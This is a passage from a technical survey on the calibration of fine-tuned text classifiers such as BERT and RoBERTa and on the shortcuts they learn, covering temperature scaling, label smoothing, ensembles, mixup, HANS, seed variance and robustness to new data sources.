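Temperature scaling cut ECE to about 1 on all three training sources. On new text, it worked only where the two sources needed similar temperatures. The best temperature was 1.20 for SNLI and 1.41 for MNLI, and scaling with SNLI's temperature halved ECE on MNLI. QQP's best temperature was 1.34, but the tweets needed 2.91, and their ECE fell by little more than a point. SWAG's was almost exactly 1, which leaves confidence almost unchanged, while HellaSWAG needed 3.61. If the logits of two classes differ by 3, a temperature of 1 gives a confidence of 0.95, and 3.61 gives 0.70. Testing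 on held-out SWAG questions could not have revealed this problem, because BERT was far more accurate on them than on HellaSWAG.

The table lists a temperature of 0.99 for SWAG, where ECE falls from 2.5 to 0.9. Dividing logits by 0.99 changes confidence by only a fraction of a percentage point, which is too little to produce that drop. The published temperature may be an average over training runs that needed different corrections.

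Smoothing had the opposite pattern. It more than halved BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG and cut RoBERTa's from 11.9 to 2.1, but it raised both models' ECE on the training sources to between 6 and 10. Both models were already nearly calibrated on those sources, so the added error is almost certainly underconfidence. Smoothing lowers confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and it helps where the classifier is overconfident by a similar amount. RoBERTa was only mildly miscalibrated on MNLI, and smoothing raised its ECE there from 3.6 to 4.5. Applying a temperature to the smoothed models raised their ECE further on all three training sources, and Desai and Durrett do not explain why.

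Chen and colleagues later got a different ranking when they tested RoBERTa on six unfamiliar datasets, two each for inference, sentiment and toxic comments. Temperature scaling beat smoothing on five of them. Their RoBERTa was ten points overconfident on MNLI, its training source, so it needed a strong correction there (ECE fell from 9.5 to 0.9), and the same correction lowered its confidence on new text. Desai and Durrett's models needed hardly any correction on their training sources, so scaling barely changed their confidence on new text. How much temperature scaling helps on new text therefore depends partly on how overconfident the classifier was on familiar text, which does not predict how far its accuracy will fall.

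Even the stronger correction was far too weak for ANLI, the inference dataset that people wrote to fool a model. RoBERTa's ECE on ANLI fell only from 61.1 to 45.6. Scaling lowered RoBERTa's confidence by about 16 points when it was right and 15 when it was wrong, so it was still more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

### Dropout sampling and ensembles

A developer can average several predictions instead of adjusting one. Dropout, a standard training technique, sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, typically 10% in BERT. Developers normally switch it off after training, but in dropout sampling they leave it on, run the same text through the network several times and average the probabilities. If two passes give the positive class 0.99 and 0.71, the average is 0.85. The method lowers confidence only on texts where zeroing different values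 changes the probabilities. It needs no extra training, but ten passes take about ten times as long as one.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained classifiers, which multiplies the computation needed for training and use. Xiao and colleagues compared an ensemble of five with ten dropout passes and with temperature scaling, on three tasks and five encoders. Temperature scaling reduced ECE most, followed by dropout sampling and then ensembles, although the ensembles also made fewer errors. A fourth method, which replaced the fixed weights of the output layer with probability distributions and averaged 50 samples from them, made calibration worse. The other three methods reduced ECE more on unfamiliar text, where it was higher to begin with.

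Xiao and colleagues suggest that ensembles help less than expected because all the members start from the same pretrained weights and so make similar mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an ensemble left RoBERTa's ECE essentially unchanged, at 9.7 on MNLI and 60.5 on ANLI.

Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*. They trained RoBERTa on SST-2, TREC (questions sorted into six types) and 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics). On 20 Newsgroups, an ensemble cut ECE from 9.5 to 7.9 with all the training data and from 11.4 to 7.5 with a tenth of it. The ensemble's models disagreed more often when trained on less data. With all the data, they fitted the same examples so closely that their predictions converged, and averaging could correct little.

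Kim and colleagues also tried a faster ensemble whose members share all but their first and last layers. With two members, it took about 15% longer to train and run than a single RoBERTa, whereas two full models took twice as long as one. On 20 Newsgroups with a tenth of the data, its ECE was 5.6, better than the full ensemble's.

### Mixing training examples

Mixing methods, usually called mixup, create artificial training examples between real ones. They take two examples and a random share $\lambda$, and combine both the inputs and the labels:

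$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde{x}, \qquad y' = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\tilde{y}$$

Mixup methods train the classifier on blends of two examples. Mixing 70% of a positive review with 30% of a negative one, for instance, gives an example whose target is 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative. Words can't be averaged directly, so these methods average vectors, either the token embeddings at the input or representations further up the network. The classifier then trains on inputs for which full confidence is wrong. Mixup adds little computation because the classifier needs no extra passes at inference.

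Kim and colleagues mixed the summary vectors from the last layer. When they used all the training data, ECE fell from 2.4 to 1.6 on TREC, from 4.1 to 3.6 on SST-2 and from 9.5 to 8.7 on 20 Newsgroups. Randomly replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words in the training texts reduced ECE by similar amounts. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the same word edits lowered RoBERTa's ECE on Amazon reviews but raised it on MNLI and on a dataset of toxic comments.

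A mixture of two unrelated texts may not resemble any real text, so training on it may teach the classifier little about real ones. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this by taking much smaller steps away from real texts. They added two terms, called regularisers, to the loss.

The first method is for familiar text. It pairs each training example with another chosen at random, then shifts the example's input vectors very slightly in the direction that makes BERT's internal representation of it more like that of the other example. BERT trains on the shifted example with a mixed label, which is 90% the original label and 10% the other example's. If both examples have the same label, the target stays at 100%, so unlike label smoothing, this method doesn't lower every target.

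The second regulariser is for unfamiliar text. It shifts the input vectors up to ten times as far as the first does, in the direction that most increases the loss, and treats the result as a stand-in for text unlike the training data. BERT learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes on these shifted inputs. Each training step needs two extra gradient calculations and uses three versions of every example, but the finished classifier runs at its normal speed.

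Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on six classification tasks built from newsgroup posts, scientific abstracts and Yahoo questions. The figures below are their results averaged over the six tasks.

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 9.2 |
| Mixing vectors from the last layer | 6.5 |
| Dropout sampling, 10 passes | 6.1 |
| Mixing input vectors | 5.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 |
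| Label smoothing | 4.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 4.5 |
| The two regularisers | 3.5 |

The entropy penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the probabilities become more concentrated on one class. It came second in Kong and colleagues' comparison but barely changed ECE when Kim and colleagues used it with cross-entropy, probably because the two teams chose the penalty's strength differently. Kong and colleagues tried values of 0.05 and above and chose the one with the lowest ECE on held-out data, while Kim and colleagues chose for accuracy and ended up with 0.001.

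Accuracy stayed within about half a point of plain BERT's on every task. Kong and colleagues report that removing either regulariser makes results worse, but their figures show this only for some settings. On newsgroup posts from 15 topics, the first regulariser alone, with a larger shift, gave a lower ECE (2.8 against 3.7) and higher accuracy (88.7% against 87.4%) than the two together. The second was more useful for detecting text from a different source. When they mixed film-review sentences in with the newsgroup posts and flagged texts with low confidence, the detection score was 63.9 with both regularisers and at most 43.9 with the first alone.

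These foreign texts belonged to none of the classifier's classes, so any label it chose was wrong and low confidence was always appropriate. Kong and colleagues did not measure ECE on text from a new source with the same labels, such as restaurant reviews for a film-review classifier. Their results show that the classifier is less confident on foreign text, but not that its confidence matches its accuracy when a correct label exists.

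### Other losses and combinations

Some researchers replace cross-entropy altogether. Focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the classifier gets an example right with more confidence:

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\ln p_y$$

At $\gamma = 3$ and a probability of 0.95, focal loss multiplies an example's loss by 0.05³, about one eight-thousandth, so examples that the classifier already labels confidently have almost no effect on training. Xiao and colleagues compared five losses on BERT and recommend focal loss because its ECE was competitively low on both familiar and unfamiliar text. They found less benefit from the Brier loss, the squared difference between the probabilities and the correct answer. Kim and colleagues found the Brier loss useful, especially with an entropy penalty, and their best combinations used both.

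The next table gives their ECE for RoBERTa, first with all the training data and then with a tenth of it.

| Training method | TREC | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 2.4 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 7.4 | 9.5 / 11.4 |
| Brier loss and entropy penalty | 1.4 / 2.5 | 3.2 / 5.7 | 6.8 / 6.6 |
| The same, with mixing | 2.0 / 2.2 | 2.1 / 4.5 | 5.1 / 6.4 |
| The same, with mixing and an ensemble | 2.8 / 3.2 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 3.7 / 2.0 |

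Each addition improved calibration on SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups. The full combination was also slightly more accurate than plain RoBERTa on both datasets, whereas the Brier loss alone tended to reduce accuracy when data was scarce. Kim and colleagues argue that the methods complement one another because mixing and the stricter loss keep the ensemble's members from becoming too similar.

On TREC with all the data, the full combination did worse than no correction. Its accuracy was 97.4%, so overconfidence alone could not have produced an ECE above 2.6, but its ECE was 2.8. At least part of that error must therefore be underconfidence, which suggests that several methods that each lower confidence together lowered it too far. However, the test set is so small that differences of a point mean little. Kim and colleagues tested only on text from the training source. They also did not include temperature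 scaling, which fits a single number, so their results do not show whether the full combination beats it.

### Models trained to predict errors

Chen and colleagues tested several methods that, unlike those described so far, use examples of the classifier's own mistakes. They ran a trained classifier on held-out examples and recorded whether each prediction was right. They then trained a second model, T5, to label each prediction "true" or "false" given the text and the predicted label, and used the probability of "true" as the new confidence. In other versions, a small network took the classifier's internal vectors as input instead, or a single T5 learned both to classify the text and to judge the prediction.

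On MNLI, the second model cut the average confidence in RoBERTa's wrong predictions from 87% to 34%, while confidence in its correct ones fell only from 98% to 81%. No other type of method in the comparison separated wrong predictions from correct ones so well. The small network did not separate them, with an average confidence of 86% for both.

ECE nevertheless rose from 9.5 to 18.5, because the new confidence was too low overall. A likely cause is that Chen and colleagues balanced the second model's training set so that half the predictions were wrong, whereas RoBERTa was wrong on only 14% of MNLI. Adjusting for the real proportions would multiply the odds that a prediction is correct by about six, raising a confidence of 0.50 to 0.86. Chen and colleagues report no such adjustment.

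On unfamiliar text, the second model's errors added to those of the first. For a RoBERTa model trained on Amazon reviews and tested on film reviews, predicted confidence averaged 32% while accuracy was 70%. On ANLI, it averaged 25% for correct predictions and 39% for wrong ones, so the less confident answers tended to be more reliable. ECE on ANLI was 45.5, almost the same as with temperature scaling.

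The method also needs thousands of labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on. Chen, Wang and Ji (2023), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators*, removed that requirement by splitting the training set in two. They trained a model on each half and used it to label the other half, which gave them correct and incorrect predictions to use as training data for the error-prediction task. A single T5 then learned both to classify and to predict errors. On Amazon reviews, the difference in average confidence between right and wrong predictions grew from 15 to 42 points. This makes a threshold easier to choose by hand, but the ranking of predictions hardly improved, with AUROC rising from 85.8 to 87.4. On ANLI, AUROC stayed at 44, below the 50 expected from chance.

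In their experiments on MNLI, such a model did as well from the text alone as from the text and the predicted label together, which suggests that it mostly learns to estimate how difficult a text is. What it learns about difficulty from one source may not apply to another.

### Recent work on encoders and new sources

Much of the recent work on encoders still relies on temperature scaling. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) applies it to SetFit, a classifier built on a sentence encoder, on two datasets of user requests. Scaling cut ECE from about 52 to 4.0 on one and from about 42 to 7.7 on the other, with temperatures of 10.0 and 2.97, each fitted on a calibration set for the same dataset. Piccolo and colleagues likewise fitted a separate temperature for each test set of social media posts, which requires labels from the new source.

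*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to BERT and RoBERTa. This method uses calibration data to output a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A set with several labels indicates uncertainty. On RTE, an inference task with only two labels, RoBERTa's sets contained an average of 1.84 labels even when its prediction was correct, so most of them included both labels. The chosen rate is guaranteed only if new texts come from the same source as the calibration data.

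*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails, using satellite image models with a temperature fitted on clear images. On cloudy images, applying that temperature changed ECE from 40.0 to 40.3, similar to BERT's result on HellaSWAG. A different kind of output layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clear images, the same trade-off as with label smoothing.

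*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which deals with generative models used as graders, sets out two conditions under which a correction can, in principle, carry over to a new source without new labels. The chance that a given text has a given label must be the same in both sources, and the old source must contain examples of every kind of text in the new one. A developer can then give more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new text. The move from Quora questions to tweets probably breaks the first condition, because TwitterPPDB counts tweets as paraphrases when they share a link, regardless of what they mean.

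None of these 2026 results shows an encoder that stays calibrated on a new source without labels from that source. Labelling a sample from the new source and refitting the temperature on it is more dependable, provided the sample is large enough to include some of the classifier's mistakes.

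## Shortcuts learned from the training data

Correcting a classifier's confidence does not change which features it uses to choose a label, and those features may have little to do with the task. Fine-tuning strengthens any pattern that lowers the loss on the training examples. If a surface cue usually accompanies one label, a classifier can learn this shortcut and still score well on test examples from the same source, where the cue predicts the label just as often. The shortcut fails on text where the cue does not predict the label.

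### How word overlap becomes a shortcut

In natural language inference (NLI), the first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" does not follow from the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", because the judge paid the actor. But every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a classifier that answers "entailment" whenever this happens gets the pair wrong.

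The same rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor". The two premises contain the same words, so only a classifier that uses word order can label both pairs correctly.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often the overlap rule works in the MNLI training set. The premise contains all the hypothesis's words in 2,419 of the 392,702 examples. The label is entailment in 2,158 of these, so the rule is right 89% of the time. The other 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle those 133 by adding a second crude rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

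The imbalance probably comes from how people wrote the dataset. Each writer received a premise and had to invent sentences that it entailed or contradicted. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that writers saved effort by reusing the premise's words in the entailed sentences.

Learning more than the overlap shortcut would barely reduce a classifier's training loss. Suppose the classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.89 on every pair with full overlap. If we count contradiction and neutral as one label, its average loss on those pairs is about 0.34. Learning enough grammar to get them all right would remove at most that 0.34, and because the pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, the average loss over the whole set would fall by at most about 0.002. A large network can also memorise the few pairs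 that aren't entailment, which doesn't help it classify new sentences.

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) planted a shortcut by putting an unusual quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment examples. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT on the result. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell only slightly, from 82.4% without the mark to 82.0%. When they put the mark in front of every hypothesis in a harder MNLI test set, the classifier labelled every example as entailment.

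Du and colleagues also report that classifiers learn shortcuts first. They split the MNLI training set in half according to how strongly each example seemed to involve a shortcut, and trained BERT on the shortcut half first. Accuracy on held-out examples rose during the first half and fell during the second. However, their measure gives an example a higher score if the words that mattered to the classifier after one pass through the data still mattered at the end of training. This weakens the evidence, because "shortcut" examples are partly defined as the ones the classifier learns early.

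### The HANS challenge set

McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether classifiers trained on MNLI use the overlap rule or two narrower versions of it. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy on pairs where each rule gives the right answer and on pairs where it gives the wrong one.

| Heuristic | The premise entails… | Example where it fails | Rule right | Rule wrong |
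|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

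For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it works and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. One template pairs a premise of the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" with a hypothesis made from the second noun and the verb, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order. A pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would be too easy, because a classifier could reject the hypothesis as absurd.

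BERT was 84% accurate on MNLI, but its average accuracy over the six HANS groups in the table is only 55%. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and either guessing or always answering "entailment" would score 50%.

BERT's accuracy on overlap cases, 16% overall, varied widely by sentence type. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", as in "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists". It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, and none of the passives, which include the example of the actor and the judge.

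People find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors follow a different pattern from BERT's. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. Online workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded about half of them for failing simple control questions, while such workers scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. The workers did about equally well when the right answer was entailment (75%) and when it wasn't (77%), whereas almost all of BERT's errors were on examples where it wasn't.

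A low HANS score is consistent with BERT using these heuristics but does not prove it, because BERT might predict "entailment" for odd, formulaic sentences for some other reason. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for shortcuts more directly. They used a generative model to propose surface patterns and kept ten that correlated with a label in MNLI. They then used a model to edit examples, removing a pattern while preserving the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they concluded that the classifier had been using the pattern.

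BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Both used word overlap as a cue for entailment. Most edits preserved the label (94 of 100 in an audit), but the exceptions add some noise. An edit also often removed several patterns at once, so the effect of any single pattern may be smaller than measured.

The tenth pattern was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern in the training data, yet removing it had no reliable effect on either classifier. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a classifier depends on it.

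### Training data or architecture

BERT might fail on HANS because it cannot represent the grammar involved, or because training on MNLI did too little to make it use grammar it already represents. The architecture clearly explains the failure of Decomposable Attention, the older network that ignores word order. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to each model's training data, Decomposable Attention still scored only 26% on the overlap cases where the rule fails, while BERT reached 100%.

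McCoy and colleagues blame the training data for much of BERT's failure. The same pretrained BERT had done well in earlier tests of matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. But after fine-tuning on MNLI, which is far smaller than the pretraining text, it got every subject-object swap wrong.

Min and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a few examples of one construction to the training set and checking whether BERT improved on others. It should improve if it already represents the grammar; otherwise, each construction should need its own large set of examples. They made the new pairs by swapping the subject and object in hypotheses from MNLI, and added between 101 and 1,215 of them.

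With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT got all of HANS's subject-object swaps right. With 1,215, its accuracy on all the word-overlap cases where the rule fails rose from 28% to 73%. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs did not contain, for example from 41% to 89% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels produced no such gain, so the improvement did not come merely from making word overlap a less reliable cue.

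Passives were the exception, with accuracy reaching only 13% after swapped examples were added to the training data and 1% after passive examples were added instead. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not represent passives well enough for a few added examples to help. BERT scored perfectly after training on thousands of HANS-like pairs, which shows that the architecture can handle passives, though it may only have learned the templates.

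MNLI encourages classifiers to rely on word overlap, but how much they do so also depends on their pretraining, even when the fine-tuning data stays the same. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, RoBERTa scored 74% on HANS overall and BERT scored 52%. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) likewise links larger models and longer training to less reliance on word overlap.

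### A hundred runs of the same training

The original HANS scores came from a single fine-tuned BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the fine-tuning 100 times. All the runs used the same pretrained weights and MNLI examples, and differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
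|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, overlap rule wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence rule wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent rule wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject-object swaps only | 0% | 19% | 66% |

On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93% of MNLI examples, but on the overlap cases the best run was right more than ten times as often as the worst. The original 16% was somewhat low by chance, at one standard deviation below the mean.

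The design of HANS may exaggerate the spread between runs. A thousand sentences from one template test almost the same thing, so a small shift in a classifier's behaviour can change hundreds of answers at once. But the runs also differ in a way that does not depend on HANS.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of two of the same runs and mixed them in varying proportions:

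$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

They measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI examples. The loss stayed low all the way between two runs if both did well or both did badly on the overlap cases, but rose in between if only one did well. The runs therefore fall into two groups, each in its own low-loss region of weights, and small random differences early in training can decide which region a run ends up in. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) finds that the groups differ mainly in the later layers of the encoder.

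Training for longer is unlikely to improve a poor run. Juneja and colleagues tracked BERT classifiers during training on QQP, a dataset of question pairs, and found a similar split between better and poorer runs. Some poor runs near the boundary moved towards the better group, but runs well inside either group moved deeper into it.

A developer who trains several classifiers and keeps the one with the best MNLI score is choosing between scores that differ by about a point at most. With 9,815 test examples, a half-point gap between two runs could easily be chance. Juneja and colleagues found that MNLI performance differed between their two groups, so the test score gives some information, but it is a poor guide to an overlap score that varies by 50 points. Retraining a classifier with the same data and settings can also change how it treats unusual sentences without visibly changing its test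 score.

The same problem affects comparisons between architectures. A researcher who trains each one only once may mistake a lucky run for a better architecture. On some datasets, even the ordinary test score varies substantially between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.8 across five runs on COPA, a small set of cause-and-effect questions, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

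Testing the runs on a challenge set is more useful, but it only detects the shortcuts that the set covers. In Juneja and colleagues' results, runs that avoided the overlap shortcut tended to do worse on the constituent cases. These runs were sensitive to grammatical structure and had learned a shortcut that depends on it. A developer who chose a run by overlap score alone would tend to pick one that relies on this other shortcut.

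### Do better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts?

Bihani and Rayz (2024) argue in *The Reliability Paradox* that models with lower calibration error tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART) on eight datasets and measured expected calibration error (ECE) and the share of predictions that appeared to rest on shortcuts. If they are right, choosing a classifier for its calibration could mean choosing one that generalises worse.

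Their test for shortcuts, which they took from Du and colleagues, has two parts. The first is integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each token contributed to a prediction. It starts from a blank input $b$, with every token vector set to zero, and moves to the real input $x$ in $m$ small steps. At each step it records how sensitive the predicted probability $p$ is to each token's vector, then averages these sensitivities and multiplies by the distance travelled:

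$$\text{IG}(x) = (x-b)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\, p\!\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)}{\partial x}$$

Bihani and Rayz reduce the result to one number per token and keep the top three tokens in each text. The second part is local mutual information, which scores how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $y$ in the dataset:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

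Each label has a list of the 5% of words that score highest for it. A prediction counts as relying on a shortcut if the top tokens in the text appear on the list for the predicted label.

This test does not distinguish shortcuts from legitimate evidence. Bihani and Rayz's example of a shortcut is "awesome" in "This is awesome!", which any reader would also take as evidence of a positive review. They acknowledge that such words generalise better than punctuation does, and that topic words in AG News can be genuine cues, but they count all of these as shortcuts in their main figure. Du and colleagues designed the test for language inference and fact-checking, where a single word should rarely settle how two texts are related, whereas a single word can be good evidence of sentiment.

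Ravuru and Srivastava found ten word patterns in each of SST-2 and IMDb that correlated strongly with the label. They could test five on SST-2 and eight on IMDb by editing the text, and BERT depended on none of them. Removing a pattern while keeping the sentiment changed BERT's predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. They used only one training run, but the result suggests that not every word that correlates with a label is a shortcut.

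Mutual information also favours common words. Suppose a set of reviews has 100,000 words, half of them in positive reviews. If "awesome" occurs 50 times, 48 of them in positive reviews, it scores 0.00048 × ln(0.96/0.5), or about 0.0003. If "the" occurs 5,000 times, 2,550 of them in positive reviews, it scores 0.0255 × ln(0.51/0.5), or about 0.0005, although it barely helps predict the label. With common words on the list, even tokens picked at random will often match. Bihani and Rayz call their shortcut rates "more than chance" because all the rates exceed 50%, but they do not measure how often random tokens would match.

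The attribution step can also pick out the wrong tokens. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on data with planted tokens that determined the label, so they knew which tokens mattered. When they used integrated gradients with an all-zero starting point, only 29% to 59% of the top-ranked tokens were planted ones. A simpler method, based only on the size of the gradient, scored between 87% and 100%. Their version of integrated gradients combines the numbers slightly differently from Bihani and Rayz's, so the error rates may not carry over exactly.

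The calibration figures raise a separate doubt. The next table shows three of the eight datasets. Each cell gives the share of shortcut predictions, the F1 score (which resembles accuracy) and the ECE, all out of 100. The F1 scores are approximate because each is the product of two published figures.

| Model | SST-2 | Irony (tweets) | TREC (question types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89 / 92 / 44 | 72 / 39 / 15 | 97 / 73 / 39 |
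| RoBERTa | 85 / 94 / 45 | 84 / 34 / 14 | 85 / 69 / 11 |
| DeBERTa | 85 / 95 / 47 | 86 / 65 / 35 | 95 / 94 / 3 |
| ALBERT | 85 / 90 / 44 | 80 / 58 / 29 | 94 / 89 / 5 |
| BART | 84 / 94 / 45 | 72 / 60 / 31 | 91 / 94 / 2 |

The SST-2 column is hard to believe. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is never below 0.5. If BERT is right about 92% of the time, overconfidence alone can produce an ECE of at most 8, and underconfidence alone at most 42. The reported ECE is 44, and those of the other four models also exceed their limits. BERT could reach 44 only if it was barely confident in most of its right answers and very confident in many of its wrong ones.

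One possible explanation is that Bihani and Rayz used the probability of the positive class as the confidence for every text. A correct negative prediction made with 95% confidence would then count as a correct prediction made with 5% confidence. For a classifier that is 92% accurate, has a mean confidence of 94% and predicts each class half the time, this mistake would raise the ECE from its true value of about 2 to about 44. It would also make models look worse calibrated the more accurate they are. The published figures are consistent with this explanation but are not enough to confirm it.

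On Irony, BERT and RoBERTa have the lowest calibration error, but their F1 scores of 39 and 34 suggest that they barely learned the task. Bihani and Rayz base their conclusion on a trade-off score, F1 divided by the share of shortcut predictions, and treat a low score as a sign of heavy reliance on shortcuts. But an inaccurate model can also get a low score. BERT, for example, has the smallest share of shortcut predictions on Irony but the second-lowest trade-off score.

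The claimed pattern is clearest on three of the four two-class datasets, namely SST-2, Irony and CoLA, which is used to test whether models can recognise grammatical sentences. It reverses on the six-class TREC dataset, where the lower a model's trade-off score, the higher its ECE. BERT has both the most shortcut predictions on TREC and by far the worst calibration. Five models would be too few to establish a general relationship even if the figures were sound, especially as the models differ in size, design and pretraining all at once.

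Bihani and Rayz argue more convincingly that low ECE does not rule out shortcuts. For example, a classifier could use the overlap rule, giving entailment a probability of 0.89 whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. It would be perfectly calibrated on those pairs in MNLI, because 89% of them are entailments. On the HANS pairs where the rule fails, it would be just as confident but always wrong.

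## Performance on unfamiliar text

Researchers wrote HANS to expose classifiers that rely on particular shortcuts. In everyday use, a classifier more often receives text that nobody designed to mislead it, such as reviews from another website. A film-review classifier should still choose the correct one of its two labels for a restaurant review. Neither label fits a soup recipe, so its confidence should be low enough for a program to set the recipe aside. A classifier can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

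### Accuracy on a new source

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied both problems in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using seven datasets and thirteen models. The simplest models only counted words or averaged ready-made word vectors. Others were older neural networks, such as LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. The rest were pretrained transformers: two sizes of BERT, the large version of RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

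Each shift between training and test data came from either splitting one dataset (Yelp by cuisine, Amazon by product, MNLI by genre) or pairing two datasets for the same task. The table gives accuracy for the pairing of SST-2's short review sentences with IMDb's full reviews.

| Model | SST-2, tested on SST-2 | SST-2, tested on IMDb | IMDb, tested on IMDb | IMDb, tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
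| Word counts | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| Convolutional network | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| BERT base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

BERT's accuracy fell about four points both from IMDb to SST-2 and from SST-2 to IMDb, while the LSTM's fell 26 points from IMDb's whole reviews to SST-2's sentences. The pretrained models were the most accurate on new text in both directions, but they did not always have the smallest drop. The convolutional network lost slightly less than BERT from SST-2 to IMDb, though it started seven points lower.

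Several other shifts made almost no difference. BERT trained on MNLI's telephone conversations was 81.4% accurate on them and 82.3% accurate on letters. Trained on reviews of American restaurants, it did as well or slightly better on reviews of Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones. Performance on predicting Amazon star ratings transferred less well. BERT did well when moved from men's to women's clothing but poorly when moved from baby clothes to music. On one test of sentence similarity, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.87 on news headlines, which it was trained on, to 0.70 on sentences from another news collection.

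In computer vision, larger models tend to lose less accuracy on data from new sources. Hendrycks and colleagues found no such effect for BERT. From SST-2 to IMDb, the large version lost 5.3 points and the base version lost 4.4, although the large version was still slightly more accurate on IMDb. RoBERTa lost only 2.8. They attribute this partly to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining text, but point out that the amount of text cannot explain everything, because one set of word vectors used by the older models was trained on about 840 billion tokens, whereas BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion.

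They also warn that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make a classifier less robust. Their clearest example comes from ReCoRD, a set of questions about news articles. DistilBERT trained on CNN articles answered 45.0% of CNN questions correctly and 34.8% of Daily Mail questions, a loss of 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for BERT base.

But the Daily Mail questions were harder for both models, whichever source they had trained on, so a fairer comparison keeps the test questions the same and changes the training source. On the Daily Mail questions, DistilBERT scored 36.7% after training on Daily Mail articles and 1.9 points less after training on CNN. On the CNN questions, training on Daily Mail instead of CNN lowered its score by 1.1 points. The corresponding drops for BERT were 1.5 and 1.4 points. DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT, but by this measure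 it was no more sensitive to the change of source. On MNLI, DistilBERT lost one to three points more than BERT, while on Yelp its accuracy rose in eight of twelve moves between cuisines. The evidence that distillation harms generalisation is therefore weak.

### A benchmark of harder shifts

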